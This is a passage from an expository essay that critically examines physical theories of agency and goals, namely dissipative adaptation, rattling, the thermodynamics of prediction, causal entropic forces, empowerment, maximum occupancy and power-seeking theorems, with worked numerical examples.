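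Du and colleagues could then produce either pattern by biasing the simulation. They ran many copies at once, regularly duplicating those that had dissipated more and deleting those that had dissipated less, and the particles formed stripes. When they favoured low dissipation instead, the particles formed groups of three. Favouring low dissipation also raised the share of particles in groups of three from about 10% to 70% under different conditions that normally produce disorder. Dissipation can therefore be useful for controlling assembly, but in these simulations the researchers imposed the selection.

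### Low rattling

Later work by England and his colleagues replaces dissipation with a quantity called rattling, which measures how strongly and irregularly a drive shakes a system in a given arrangement. Suppose a system alternates between two arrangements. In one, the drive shakes it so irregularly that it leaves after one second on average. In the other, which is calmer, it stays for ten seconds on average. An observer who looks at a random moment will find the system in the calmer arrangement 91% of the time, because it takes longer to leave that arrangement and not because anything pulls it there.

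Pavel Chvykov and colleagues, including England, turned this into a prediction in 2021. If R is the rattling of an arrangement, the probability of finding the system there is roughly

p ∝ exp(−γR)

where γ is a constant of order one. R is half the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix that describes how far and in which directions the drive randomly moves the system. The formula has the same form as the rule for energies at equilibrium, with rattling in place of energy. It requires the motion to be complicated enough to treat as mostly random, so it is an approximation and not a law like the fluctuation relation.

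They tested the formula with small robots called smarticles, each with two flapping arms. A single smarticle cannot crawl, but several in a ring push one another around. When their arms followed a regular pattern, three smarticles often fell into an orderly, repeating "dance", and the arrangements with low rattling were the most common. A different arm pattern produced different dances, and making the arm movements more random removed the order.

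A system can absorb a lot of energy and still have low rattling. The dancing robots keep moving and using power, but their pushes are regular, so the group stays in the same dance. Rattling therefore better explains the mixed results above, since a state can last because it absorbs little energy or because it absorbs a lot in a regular way. It also addresses the gap in the earlier argument, because it depends directly on how fast a system leaves each arrangement. But predicting which arrangements will last requires knowing how the system responds to the drive in each one.

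### Does a good fit amount to a goal?

A system adapted in England's sense carries information about its past drive. An observer could infer something about that drive from the resonant frequency of Kachman's particles or the shape of Kedia's springs. Such systems may also be optimizers in Flint's broad sense, since they can reach a small set of arrangements from many starting points and may return to them after a disturbance.

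However, a wine glass that shatters when a singer holds the right note also fits the description of dissipative adaptation. The glass resonates with the note and absorbs energy until it breaks. Breaking releases heat and is practically irreversible. The pieces no longer respond to the note, so this is an energy-avoiding outcome. Saying that the glass had the goal of escaping the sound would add nothing to a description of the vibrations and the crack.

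The results also do not point to one quantity that driven matter optimizes. The drive, the possible arrangements and the barriers between them determine whether a system ends up absorbing more energy or less. An observer could always call the final state the system's goal afterwards, just as one could say that the broken thermostat's goal is to stay at 20 °C.

If its food moves, a bacterium turns and swims toward it, so its behaviour changes while the result stays the same. The robots, by contrast, lose their old dance when the arm pattern changes and may settle into a new one, with no result that they keep bringing about under both patterns. Adaptation to a drive might still help to explain how systems with goals arise, for example by producing chemistry on which natural selection could later act, but it does not show which systems already have goals. Perunov and colleagues suggest that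 the same principle may apply to sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes as well as organisms, so a test based on it would group the hurricane with the bacterium.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and wants AI and other technology to develop as fast as possible. Two of its founders, writing as Bayeslord and Beff Jezos (whom *Forbes* later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon), based its principles partly on thermodynamics. They argued that physics makes matter likely to evolve toward forms that capture and dissipate more free energy, and that intelligent civilizations do this especially well. They concluded that the universe is biased toward larger and smarter civilizations, and that people should follow what they called the "will of the universe".

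The physics does not support the first step. The fluctuation relation makes a dissipative path likelier than its own reverse, but it does not establish whether a future with more intelligence is likelier than one without it. The tests of dissipative adaptation found states that absorb little energy as well as states that absorb a lot, and none of the tests involved intelligence.

Intelligence and dissipation are also only loosely connected, as the wildfire and firefighters example showed. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a hundredth of what an electric kettle uses. If physics favoured whatever dissipates most, it would favour many things over minds. Even a proven tendency toward more intelligence would not show that people ought to speed it up, just as the fact that an untended house will very likely fall down gives its owner no reason to make it fall sooner.

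A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. A society that captures more energy can support more people and machines, and may outcompete one that captures less. Intelligence can help a society find energy that would otherwise go unused. The fluctuation relation does not imply this argument about competition between societies, so its supporters would have to defend it with evidence from history and economics.

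## Does energy efficiency require a system to predict?

Matter that a drive has shaped carries information about the drive's past. Some of that information may help predict what the drive will do next, and the rest is out of date. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) proved that holding out-of-date information wastes energy, and calculated how much. The paper concluded that any system that keeps a memory of its surroundings and runs as efficiently as possible must be predictive. But efficiency does not require a system to keep a memory, so the result does not derive prediction, one of the abilities people associate with agents, from energy efficiency alone.

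### The cost of out-of-date memory

The proof concerns a system that responds to a changing signal, such as the sugar concentration around a bacterium. Let x be the present value of the signal, x′ the next value and s the state of the system. The system's energy depends on its state and the signal. In each time step, the signal first changes from x to x′ while the system stays in state s, and this change does work on the system. The signal then stays fixed while the system moves to a new state and exchanges heat with its surroundings at temperature T.

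Two amounts of mutual information matter. The memory, I_mem, is the information that s carries about x, and the prediction, I_pred, is the information that s carries about x′. The proof also needs the free energy of a system that may be out of equilibrium:

F = ⟨E⟩ − kT·H(s|x)

⟨E⟩ is the average energy, and H(s|x) is the remaining uncertainty about the system's state, in nats, for someone who knows the signal.

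When the signal changes, the average energy rises by exactly the work done, W. The state has not changed, but the new signal value is usually a worse guide to it than the old one, so the uncertainty rises from H(s|x) to H(s|x′). The free energy therefore rises by less than W, and the difference is lost:

W_diss = W − ΔF = kT·[H(s|x′) − H(s|x)]

H(s) is the same before and after the change, so the memory exceeds the prediction by exactly this rise in uncertainty:

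W_diss = kT·(I_mem − I_pred)

Still and colleagues call the difference nonpredictive information, or "nostalgia". No heat leaves the system at this point. The work counts as lost because someone who knows only the new signal value can't recover it, although someone who also remembered the old value could in principle recover all of it.

The system loses more free energy when it settles toward equilibrium after each change. Adding up all the steps gives a lower limit on the total:

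total W_diss ≥ kT × the sum of (I_mem − I_pred) over all steps

By the same reasoning, the Landauer limit is higher for a memory that responds to a signal. If such a memory erases one bit while it holds 0.41 bits of nonpredictive information, it must release at least 1.41 kT ln 2 of heat, or 4.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin.

The proof allows the signal to follow any pattern, but it restricts the system. The system must start in equilibrium with a single heat bath, and its next state must depend only on its present state and the current signal. It would settle into equilibrium if the signal stopped changing, so unlike a living cell, it cannot have its own fuel supply. It also cannot influence the signal, which is a serious restriction for a theory of agency because agents act on their surroundings. A thermostat's sensor would qualify if the heater were disconnected, but not when the heater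 is warming the room that the sensor measures.

### A signal with two values

Suppose the signal is either 0 or 1 and flips with probability 0.25 at each step. The system also has two states and matches the present signal 90% of the time, which gives it 0.53 bits of memory. It will match the next signal if it matches now and the signal stays put, or if it is wrong now and the signal flips:

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

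A 70% match provides only 0.12 bits of information. The other 0.41 bits are nonpredictive and require about 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step at 300 kelvin.

The total loss is larger. For the system to match the signal 90% of the time at equilibrium, the mismatched state must have 2.2 kT (kT ln 9) more energy than the matched one. Each step raises the share of mismatches from 10% to 30%, so the signal does 0.2 × 2.2 kT = 0.44 kT of work on average. If the system settles fully before the next step, it releases all of this work as heat, about 1.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nonpredictive information accounts for 65% of the total loss.

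The result depends strongly on how closely the system follows the signal.

| Match with present signal | Memory (bits) | Prediction (bits) | Nonpredictive information (bits) | Resulting loss per step (10⁻²¹ J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 1.18 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 2.33 |

The system that predicts best also wastes the most energy. The one that does not respond to the signal wastes no energy, but it cannot predict anything. If saving energy were the only goal, the best system would therefore be one with no memory.

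### Why remember anything?

Prediction saves energy only if a system needs a memory for some other reason. Suppose one lamp switches on or off at random every second and another changes once a day. A sensor that copies the random lamp holds one bit about it but cannot predict its next state, so it dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy every second. A sensor that copies the slow lamp also holds one bit but dissipates almost no energy. A device that has to track one of the lamps therefore uses less energy if it tracks the slow one, but a device that doesn't have to track either saves no energy by doing so.

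Still and colleagues reply that many biological functions require a system to correspond to its environment, so it must have some memory. That is true of a bacterium that has to find food, but then the need for food explains the memory, rather than energy efficiency. The amount of energy that could be saved is also small. The system in the example loses 0.29 kT per step to nonpredictive information, so one molecule of ATP would supply enough energy to make up for the loss over about 70 steps. As evidence that efficiency matters in biology, Still and colleagues cite two molecular motors that come close to 100% efficiency under natural conditions. The measurements are good evidence about those motors, but neither tested prediction.

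Reproduction can be a better reason to predict than energy efficiency. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) discusses a population in which each organism uses its sensor to choose between several forms, only one of which can reproduce in a given environment. If the organisms choose as well as possible, each bit of predictive information adds one doubling per generation to the population's long-run growth. The 0.12 bits in the example would make each generation about 9% larger than it would otherwise be. Organisms with no memory would save a little energy but lose this extra growth.

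### Prediction and dissipation in model sensors

How close the limit comes to the actual dissipation depends on the sensor. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, studied two-state systems whose environment switches between two conditions. When the environment changes much more slowly than the system responds, nonpredictive information accounts for nearly all the dissipation. In the example above, its share would rise from 65% to 98% if the signal flipped with probability 0.01. When the environment changes fast, the share can be as low as

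1/(1 + κ/k)

where κ is the rate at which the environment switches and k the rate at which the system settles. An environment that switches nine times as fast as the system settles could therefore reduce the share to 10%. Quenneville and Sivak derived this minimum for weak signals and found no exceptions in numerical tests with stronger ones, but they did not prove it in general.

Marzen and Crutchfield modelled an ion channel, a gate in a nerve cell's membrane that opens when several signalling molecules bind to it at once. With two molecules, the limit set by nonpredictive information was about 25% of the power the channel used. About 99% of the channel's information about the future was information about the present concentration of these molecules. When more molecules had to bind, the channel predicted better but used more power. Power use rose steadily while the gain in prediction levelled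 off, so Marzen and Crutchfield suggest that about five molecules may be preferable to ten or more.

In some cases the best predictor dissipates a lot of energy. Becker, Mugler and ten Wolde (2013), in *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing*, modelled receptors on a cell that bind molecules whose concentration rises and falls in a regular cycle. Dissipation is almost zero both for receptors that bind and release very fast, which follow the concentration exactly, and for very slow ones, which barely respond. It is greatest when the receptors' speed matches that of the cycle, and their response then lags the concentration by an eighth of a period.

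Fast receptors are best for predicting the near future. For forecasts more than about a fifth of a period ahead, slower receptors do better, and the best speed is close to the one that dissipates the most. This is because a concentration at its average level may be rising or falling, so a quarter of a period later it will be at either its peak or its lowest point. The state of fast receptors is the same in both cases. Slower receptors lag behind the concentration, so a large number of bound molecules means that the concentration peaked recently and will probably be low a quarter of a period later.

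This is consistent with the theorem, which compares memory of the present with prediction of the very next moment, but it means that the theorem can't be extended to prediction in general. The effect requires a signal whose past contains information about its future that its present value lacks. Becker and colleagues also found it for some irregular signals, but not for one that switches at random, with a chance of switching that doesn't depend on when it last switched. They suggest that sea urchin sperm may exploit the effect. The sperm swim in a helix toward an egg, so the concentration of the attractant around them oscillates about once a second. Their receptors respond at roughly the right speed to predict the concentration when the sperm turn.

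*Universal thermokinetic decomposition of short-time information fluctuations* (2026) finds that, over very short times, dissipation makes a system's ability to predict fluctuate less, though it does not increase the information the system has. A sensor that uses more energy can therefore be more reliable without being better informed on average.

### Memory with a task

In later work, the system uses its memory. Still (2017), in *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations*, considers an engine like Szilard's that records data about a molecule and uses the record to extract work. At a fixed temperature, the engine dissipates at least kT for each nat it records that is irrelevant to extracting work. Suppose it records whether the molecule is in the left, middle or right third of the box. Making this record takes at least kT ln 3 of work, or 1.10 kT. "Left" and "right" each allow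 the engine to extract kT ln 2, but "middle" is useless, so the average gain is at most 0.46 kT. The engine avoids this loss if it records only which half of the box the molecule is in. Recording nothing also avoids the loss, and Still acknowledges that this is equally efficient.

The tie disappears when the engine makes its record at a low temperature T and extracts work at a higher temperature T′. The net work is then at most

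kT′ × relevant information − kT × all recorded information

With temperatures of 300 and 400 kelvin, an engine can gain up to 9.6 × 10⁻²² joules per cycle by recording the correct half, but gains no energy if it records nothing. Maximizing this expression is equivalent to the information bottleneck, a machine-learning method that compresses data while keeping what is relevant to a chosen question. The ratio T/T′ determines how strongly to compress. *Partially Observable Szilard Engines* (2021) extends the approach to engines that cannot observe the relevant quantity directly and must infer it from other data.

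Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu (2020), in *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production*, consider an agent that extracts work from a sequence of symbols, each stored in a small physical system. The agent has a model that gives a probability p for each symbol, and it leaves every symbol completely random. If there are N possible symbols, this yields kT ln(pN) of work per symbol. For L symbols the total is

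W = kT × [ln P(data | model) + L ln N]

For example, suppose the data are 100 bits that alternate between 0 and 1. An agent that expects them to alternate, but doesn't know which comes first, gains no energy from the first bit and kT ln 2 from each of the other 99, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules in total at 300 kelvin. An agent that treats the bits as fair coin flips gains nothing. One that always expects a 1 with 90% probability has to put in about 51 kT of work. An agent therefore needs memory to extract energy from the alternation. Boyd and colleagues show that an agent can extract the most work only if its memory contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future.

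Boyd and colleagues also propose a way to learn such models: run many candidate agents on the same data and keep the one that extracts the most work. Their formula implies that this agent's model also gives the data the highest probability, so maximum likelihood, a standard machine-learning method, would select the same model. But the experimenter makes this selection, and they leave open how far matter left to itself tends to maximize work. They also write that any physical system can be considered an agent, so their measure ranks systems by how well they extract work and doesn't distinguish agents from everything else.

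The agent that extracts the most work from past data can fail badly on new data. If the first three symbols are all 1, the model that fits them best has every symbol as a 1. That model gives 0 a probability of zero, so when a 0 appears, the formula gives an unlimited loss. *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (2024) addresses this problem by adding a penalty for complex models during training. It also cautions that physical processes in general are "by no means guaranteed" to maximize work.

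*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring how much a system learns per joule, and derives a limit similar to Landauer's for learners that must reuse a finite memory. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) concludes that results of this kind explain why thermodynamics matters to learning, but not what makes a learned distinction relevant. In Still's engine, the mechanism that extracts the work determines which distinctions are relevant, and whoever built the engine chose that mechanism.

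### Could dissipative adaptation produce predictors?

Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the Thermodynamics of Prediction under Dissipative Adaptation*, argues that a system's task can come from physics rather than from a builder. He begins with an apparent conflict between dissipative adaptation, which seems to favour structures that dissipate energy, and the theorem of Still and colleagues, which links prediction to avoiding dissipation.

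His solution is that a structure can open a new route for dissipating energy while wasting little itself. A structure that feeds on a flow of energy has to extract enough work from it to maintain itself. It also stores energy in its own organization, and further structures can feed on that energy, much as life on Earth feeds on sunlight. Ueltzhöffer expects the available energy differences to shrink at each level, but the work needed for maintenance may not. At the highest levels only very efficient structures could survive, and he infers that these would have to predict. They would still be thermodynamically favourable, because without them the remaining energy would not be dissipated at all.

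The argument has a gap at each stage. As Ueltzhöffer acknowledges, the fluctuation relation favours a more dissipative outcome only when the chances of returning from each outcome to the starting state are comparable, and this need not hold for complex structures. Energy is also not always scarcer at a higher level. A wildfire, for example, has abundant energy even though it feeds on a forest that grew on sunlight. Nor does scarce energy require a system to predict. A bacterial spore can survive for years on almost no energy because it shuts down nearly all its activity, including most of its responses to its surroundings.

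Ueltzhöffer's paper lists conditions for a simulation but does not run one. The energy source should be hard to use, and it should change over time in a pattern, so that a system with information about the pattern can use it more easily. The possible structures should be varied enough to include very unlikely ones, and the available work should only just exceed what a structure needs to maintain itself. Predictors might well appear under these conditions, since a structure that failed to anticipate its energy supply would disappear. But their appearance would then largely depend on the pattern in the energy source, and efficiency alone would not explain it. Boyd and colleagues mention an earlier comparison between a driven physical system and a neural network on a learning task, in which the network did markedly better.

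Ueltzhöffer hopes that prediction will distinguish living things from flames, convection cells and Jupiter's Great Red Spot. But in the sense used by Still and colleagues, prediction is only a correlation between a system's present state and the next value of a signal. The temperature of a deep lake depends on the season and hardly at all on whether a cloud passed an hour ago. Someone who measures it can therefore estimate tomorrow's sunshine almost as well as today's. This means that nearly all the lake's information about sunshine is predictive, even though the lake does not use it.

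## Is goal-directed behaviour a matter of keeping options open?

*Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) proposes a rule that makes a system's present behaviour depend on its possible futures. The system moves toward states from which many different futures are possible. Simulated objects following this rule balanced a pole, used a tool and cooperated, although nobody had given them those tasks as goals. The rule describes some kinds of planning fairly well, but no known physical process follows it without a planner.

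The rule extends a familiar idea. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules can be arranged in many more ways when they are coiled than when they are straight. Physicists call this an entropic force, and its strength is the temperature times the rate at which entropy changes with position. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced the arrangements a system can have now with the paths it can take between now and a later time τ, the horizon. The causal path entropy of a present state x is

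S_c(x, τ) = −k Σ P(path | x) ln P(path | x)

where the sum covers every path of duration τ that starts at x. For continuous motion, the sum becomes an integral. The causal entropic force is

F = T_c ∇S_c

where ∇S_c is the direction and steepness in which causal path entropy increases. The causal temperature T_c sets the strength of the push and need not be the temperature of any real object. Dewar had already used the entropy of paths to argue for maximum entropy production. By counting only paths that start from the same present state, Wissner-Gross and Freer obtained a quantity that could push on individual particles from moment to moment.

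### A corridor of five cells

Suppose a walker in a corridor of five cells can move left, move right or stay at each step, but cannot walk through the end walls. From cell 1 it can stay, which leaves it two moves for the next step, or go to cell 2, which leaves it three, so five two-step paths start from cell 1. Eight start from cell 2 and nine from cell 3.

If all n paths from a cell are equally likely, the causal path entropy is k ln n. The force then acts like a slope in energy. A walker that is also subject to thermal motion at temperature T spends time in each cell in proportion to n^(T_c/T).

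| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step paths | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Two-step paths | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Share of time with two-step horizon, T_c = T | 14% | 23% | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| Share of time with two-step horizon, T_c = 10T | 0.2% | 19% | 62% | 19% | 0.2% |

The horizon matters as well as the temperature. With a one-step horizon, cell 2 is as good as cell 3, because the wall is too far away to block any move. With a two-step horizon, cell 3 is better.

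Wissner-Gross and Freer also derive the force as an average of the random pushes a system might receive next, weighted by the diversity of the paths that follow each push. In the corridor, two of the eight paths from cell 2 start with a move left and three with a move right, so the average push is to the right. From cell 3, three paths start in each direction, so the pushes cancel.

The force disappears if the horizon is zero or if nothing in the system or its environment is random, because then each state has only one possible path. It also disappears if every position is equivalent, as in a corridor bent into a ring, where nine paths would start from every cell.

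### Four demonstrations

In the simplest simulation, the force pushed a particle to the centre of a two-dimensional box. As in the corridor, this happened because of the walls.

In another simulation, a pole hung from a cart that could move back and forth. The force acted only on the cart, yet the cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that a cart can easily swing an upright pole to any other angle, so more paths start from there. This worked only if the horizon was longer than the time the pole takes to fall through a half circle, and if kT_c was larger than the energy needed to lift it. Lifting a one-metre, one-kilogram pole from hanging to upright takes about 10 joules, so T_c would have to exceed 7 × 10²³ kelvin, while the centre of the Sun is at about 1.5 × 10⁷ kelvin. The rubber band's pull depends on its actual temperature, but no cart could be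 hot enough to produce this force in the same way.

The other two simulations imitated intelligence tests for animals. In the tool-use puzzle, a large disc represented the animal. One small disc lay in a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter, and another lay outside. The large disc knocked the outer disc into the tube, which released the trapped one. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments each had a handle, and a string connected the handles to a bar that carried a third disc. The two discs lined up and pushed their handles down together, which brought the third disc within reach.

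The researchers chose masses and drag that made pulling together work much better than pulling alone, and starting positions that required the two discs to coordinate. Such choices are normal in designing a test. It matters more that the force on a disc is calculated by counting the possible paths of all the discs, not just that one. Freeing a trapped disc adds to the total because that disc can now move, so the formula directly rewards the desired result. It would also reward breaking a plate, because the pieces can then move separately.

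### Is there a force at all?

Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argues that the published formula gives no force in the simpler simulations. If each step depends only on the present state, the entropy of a path is the sum of the average entropies of its steps. For noise with a bell-curve distribution, a step from state x contributes

½ ln det ν(x) + constant

in units of k, where ν(x) describes the size of the random pushes at x. The ordinary forces on the system, such as gravity on the pole, do not appear in this expression. They change where the pole is likely to go but not how uncertain each step is. In the simulations the random pushes are equally strong everywhere, so every starting state has the same path entropy and there is no slope to follow.

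Shorter time steps do not solve the problem, because the path entropy has no finite limit as the steps shrink. One can instead measure the entropy relative to a reference process, but the force then depends on which process is chosen, and Kappen points out that Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify one.

The corridor's walls make the noise depend on the state. If the walker picks at random among its legal moves, a step from an end cell has 1 bit of entropy and a step from any other cell has 1.58 bits. Two steps have 2.29 bits of entropy starting from cell 1 and 3.17 bits starting from cell 3. In an endless corridor, two steps would have 3.17 bits from every cell, so no force would act on the walker.

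Kappen accepts that walls could produce the push toward the centre if they absorbed the particles that hit them, but the simulations used walls that particles bounce off. A bounced path is the mirror image of a path that carries on, so the wall removes no paths. This is correct as long as paths record velocity as well as position, since a bounce then doesn't merge different paths. But Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation gives paths that leave the allowed region a probability of zero. If the software treated walls that way, the walls could have produced the push.

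Kappen also suggests that the tool-use and cooperation results might depend on hidden variables, because his proof fails when an observer sees only part of the system. The paper does not mention any such requirement. His objection does not settle what the simulated objects did, but if he is right, the formula does not explain their behaviour.

In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) objected instead that he had published the main equations nine years earlier. The four pairs of equations he compares look alike, but his probabilities are for the states a system is in, while Wissner-Gross and Freer's are for its future paths. The equations are similar mostly because both treat force as temperature times an entropy gradient, which is true of entropic forces generally. His model also lacks the time horizon that makes the later proposal about foresight.

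### Something has to compute the futures

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis criticised the proposal in the *New Yorker*. According to *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013), they objected that the physics was "made up", since real particles do not obviously behave like this. Ball, a science writer, replied that physicists often learn something by asking what would happen if a system followed a different rule. But he came to share their doubts about a promotional video, which claimed that Entropica, software based on the theory, could earn money by trading stocks "without being told to do so". Ball could not tell whether the software had made real money or only done well in a simulation.

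It is legitimate to invent a rule for a simulation, but the rule can explain how agents arise only if it also operates outside the simulation. Ball (2013) wrote that the particles had no real reason to obey the force and that the researchers "just imposed that property". A stretched rubber band pulls back because thermal motion keeps moving its molecules from one arrangement to another, which requires no calculation. A causal entropic force would instead depend on paths that the system has not taken, most of which it never will take, so something would have to work out those paths in advance and then push the particle.

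Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that this might happen if an agent learned a model of its world, used it to generate a random sample of possible futures, and estimated the force from the sample. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) notes that a system would have to predict future histories very quickly. But a system that learns a model, simulates futures and acts on the results is already a planner. The proposal states what the planner maximizes but does not explain how the planner arises. Estimating the force in software also does not make the planner's hardware follow it.

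Order in a group does not require foresight either. In *Entropically Driven Agents*, Andrecut (2025) simulated walkers that moved at random into empty neighbouring squares on a grid and stayed still while they touched at least two others. They gathered into long chains, which connected opposite sides of the grid when the walkers filled about 46% of the squares, compared with about 59% for walkers placed at random and left there. Andrecut attributes the clustering to an ordinary entropic force, though the stopping rule alone may explain it.

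Evolution could supply the planner. Wissner-Gross and Freer mention that agents which kept more futures open might survive better, and Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, rely on this idea. They assume that animals do not maximize entropy themselves but have evolved social rules that tend to do so. In their main example, eight agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, but nobody knows which is which. Mann and Garnett treat all final paths in each possible world as equally likely and average over the two worlds. The probability that all eight choose the same door is then

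(4/5)⁸ + (1/5)⁸ ≈ 17%

compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin. The agents tend to stay together because the same door is better for all of them.

In a more general version, where the number of future options is uncertain, an agent that sees A others at one door and B at the other picks the first door with probability (A + 1)/(A + B + 2). If three have gone left and one right, it goes left two times in three. Many animals similarly respond to proportions rather than absolute numbers. But the same formula, known as Laplace's rule of succession, also follows from ordinary statistics when estimating an unknown probability from a few cases. So even if the formula predicted animals' choices well, that would be weak evidence that their social rules have anything to do with future paths.

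### Agents that give up options

Many goals require an agent to reduce its options. If there is food in cell 1 of the corridor, a bacterium should go there, but the causal entropic force would push it to cell 3. A chess program aims for checkmate, which ends the game, so a program that kept as many continuations open as possible would avoid winning. A working thermostat narrows the range of temperatures a room can have over the next day, so it leaves fewer possible histories than a faulty one that switches the heater at random.

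Supporters can reply that giving up options now may create more later. A student who stays in to study gives up an evening and may gain a choice of careers. A longer time horizon accounts for the student, but not for Pacific salmon, which die after they spawn. The salmon fit the rule only if one counts their offspring's future options, and a biologist who decides to count those has already recognised that the behaviour serves reproduction.

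### Empowerment and maximum occupancy

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had proposed another measure of options in 2005. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent could send from its actions to its own later observations:

E = max I(actions; later observation)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can produce. In two steps, the walker can reach three cells from cell 1, four from cell 2 and five from cell 3, so if it can see where it is, its empowerment is 1.58, 2 and 2.32 bits respectively.

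Empowerment also favours the middle here, but it treats randomness differently from path entropy. Suppose cell 5 contains a machine that throws the walker into a random cell whatever the walker does. One step from cell 5 then has 2.32 bits of path entropy, more than the 1.58 bits of a step from cell 3. But the walker's empowerment over that step is zero, because its choice doesn't affect where it lands. A causal entropic force could therefore draw a ship into a storm that tosses it about unpredictably, while a ship steered by empowerment would stay where its rudder works. Empowerment fits our idea of having options much better.

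The agent must also be able to observe its effects. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. The choice of sensors therefore determines which effects count, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a sensor to select the parts of the future state that an agent seeks to control. Empowerment is also hard to calculate. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes true empowerment as often only an ideal to approximate.

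Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not the agent does it. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that an empowerment-driven agent compares states by their empowerment and moves toward those with higher values, rather than carrying out the choice of actions that achieves the maximum. A parked car with working controls has high empowerment if one counts the controls as its actions, but it has no goals. The measure cannot be used to find agents, because someone has to identify the actions and sensors first.

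Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues went further in 2024 with the maximum occupancy principle. Their agents treat variety itself as the reward. At each step an agent receives

α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action)

and it chooses its behaviour to maximize the total over the future, with later steps counting for less. The weights α and β set how much it values varied actions and varied results. In the corridor with two steps, α = 1, β = 0 and no discount for the later step, the best behaviour makes every legal path equally likely. From cell 1, the agent stays two times in five and moves right three times in five, since two of its five paths begin by staying. The value of each cell is the logarithm of 5, 8, 9, 8 or 5, exactly as for causal path entropy. But this agent keeps wandering through the corridor, while a strong causal entropic force would hold it near the middle.

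These agents explore widely and still appear to pursue goals, mainly because they avoid states in which they could no longer act, such as death. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, points out that the models assign an agent no entropy once it dies. But death is physically a state of high entropy, as Schrödinger noted, so an agent that maximized total entropy should seek it. The agent in the model avoids death only because the researchers separated its actions from the rest of the world and decided that a dead agent takes no actions.

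Kiefer still regards entropy maximization as the core of agency, but only under constraints. On his account, empowerment maximizes the variety of observations while requiring that actions control them. Active inference, part of Karl Friston's free-energy principle, also requires observations to match what the agent's model expects, which can include a healthy body temperature. Maximum occupancy implicitly requires the agent to continue to exist. This is a useful way to compare the theories, but it makes the constraints the difference between a living cell and a gas spreading through a room, and maximizing entropy does not explain where those constraints come from.

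### Options as a means to other goals

Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that his software "self-determines what its own objective is". He suggested that intelligence grows out of an impulse to control the future, the reverse of stories in which machines first become intelligent and then try to take over. Alexander Turner and colleagues started instead with agents that already have goals, and proved in 2021 that in many environments, most goals make it worthwhile to keep options open.

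Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one room and the right door to a hall with three rooms. Each room has a different reward, and the agent will stay forever in whichever room it enters. Of the 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the rooms, 18 put the best reward on the right. An agent that knows the rewards and chooses well will therefore go right for three quarters of the possible goals, even though it places no value on having a choice. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, this average is 0.75 in the hall and 0.5 behind the left door.

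Once in the hall, this agent enters the best room and gives up the other two. A system that valued the options themselves would have a reason to stay in the hall. The theorems therefore explain both why agents gather options and why they later give them up, which the causal entropic force does not. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) similarly argues that such behaviour in AI systems should be called instrumental actions rather than drives or goals.

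The theorems apply only to agents that choose optimally, and they count all rearrangements of the rewards equally, whereas real agents' goals may be concentrated on a few outcomes. In the example, a quarter of the goals still favour the left door.

Waiting in the middle of the corridor makes sense when an agent does not yet know which cell is best. Suppose each cell has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent will learn the rewards later and then have two moves to reach the best cell it can. On average it will get 0.75 if it waits in cell 1, 0.80 in cell 2 and 0.83 in cell 3. An agent that already knows the best cell has no reason to wait in the middle and can go straight to that cell. We also cannot infer that an object has goals from the fact that it stays where it has the most options. An object in the middle of the corridor might be an agent waiting to learn the rewards, or a marble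 that has rolled into a dip in the floor.

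## Is an agent a self-reproducing system that does work?

Theories based on open options assume that an agent continues to exist. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman made continued existence the centre of his account. In his book *Investigations* (2000), he considered a bacterium that swims toward glucose. We say that it is going to get food, as if it acted on its own behalf, but physics describes only molecules in motion. Kauffman asked what a physical system must be like for us to describe it as acting. He answered that an autonomous agent is a system that reproduces itself and carries out at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

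Kauffman (2003), in *Molecular autonomous agents*, calls this definition tentative and adds that definitions are useful or useless rather than true or false. He claims it fits all free-living organisms, although in a talk that Edge published as *The Adjacent Possible* he made an exception for "weird special cases".

### A mixture that copies DNA

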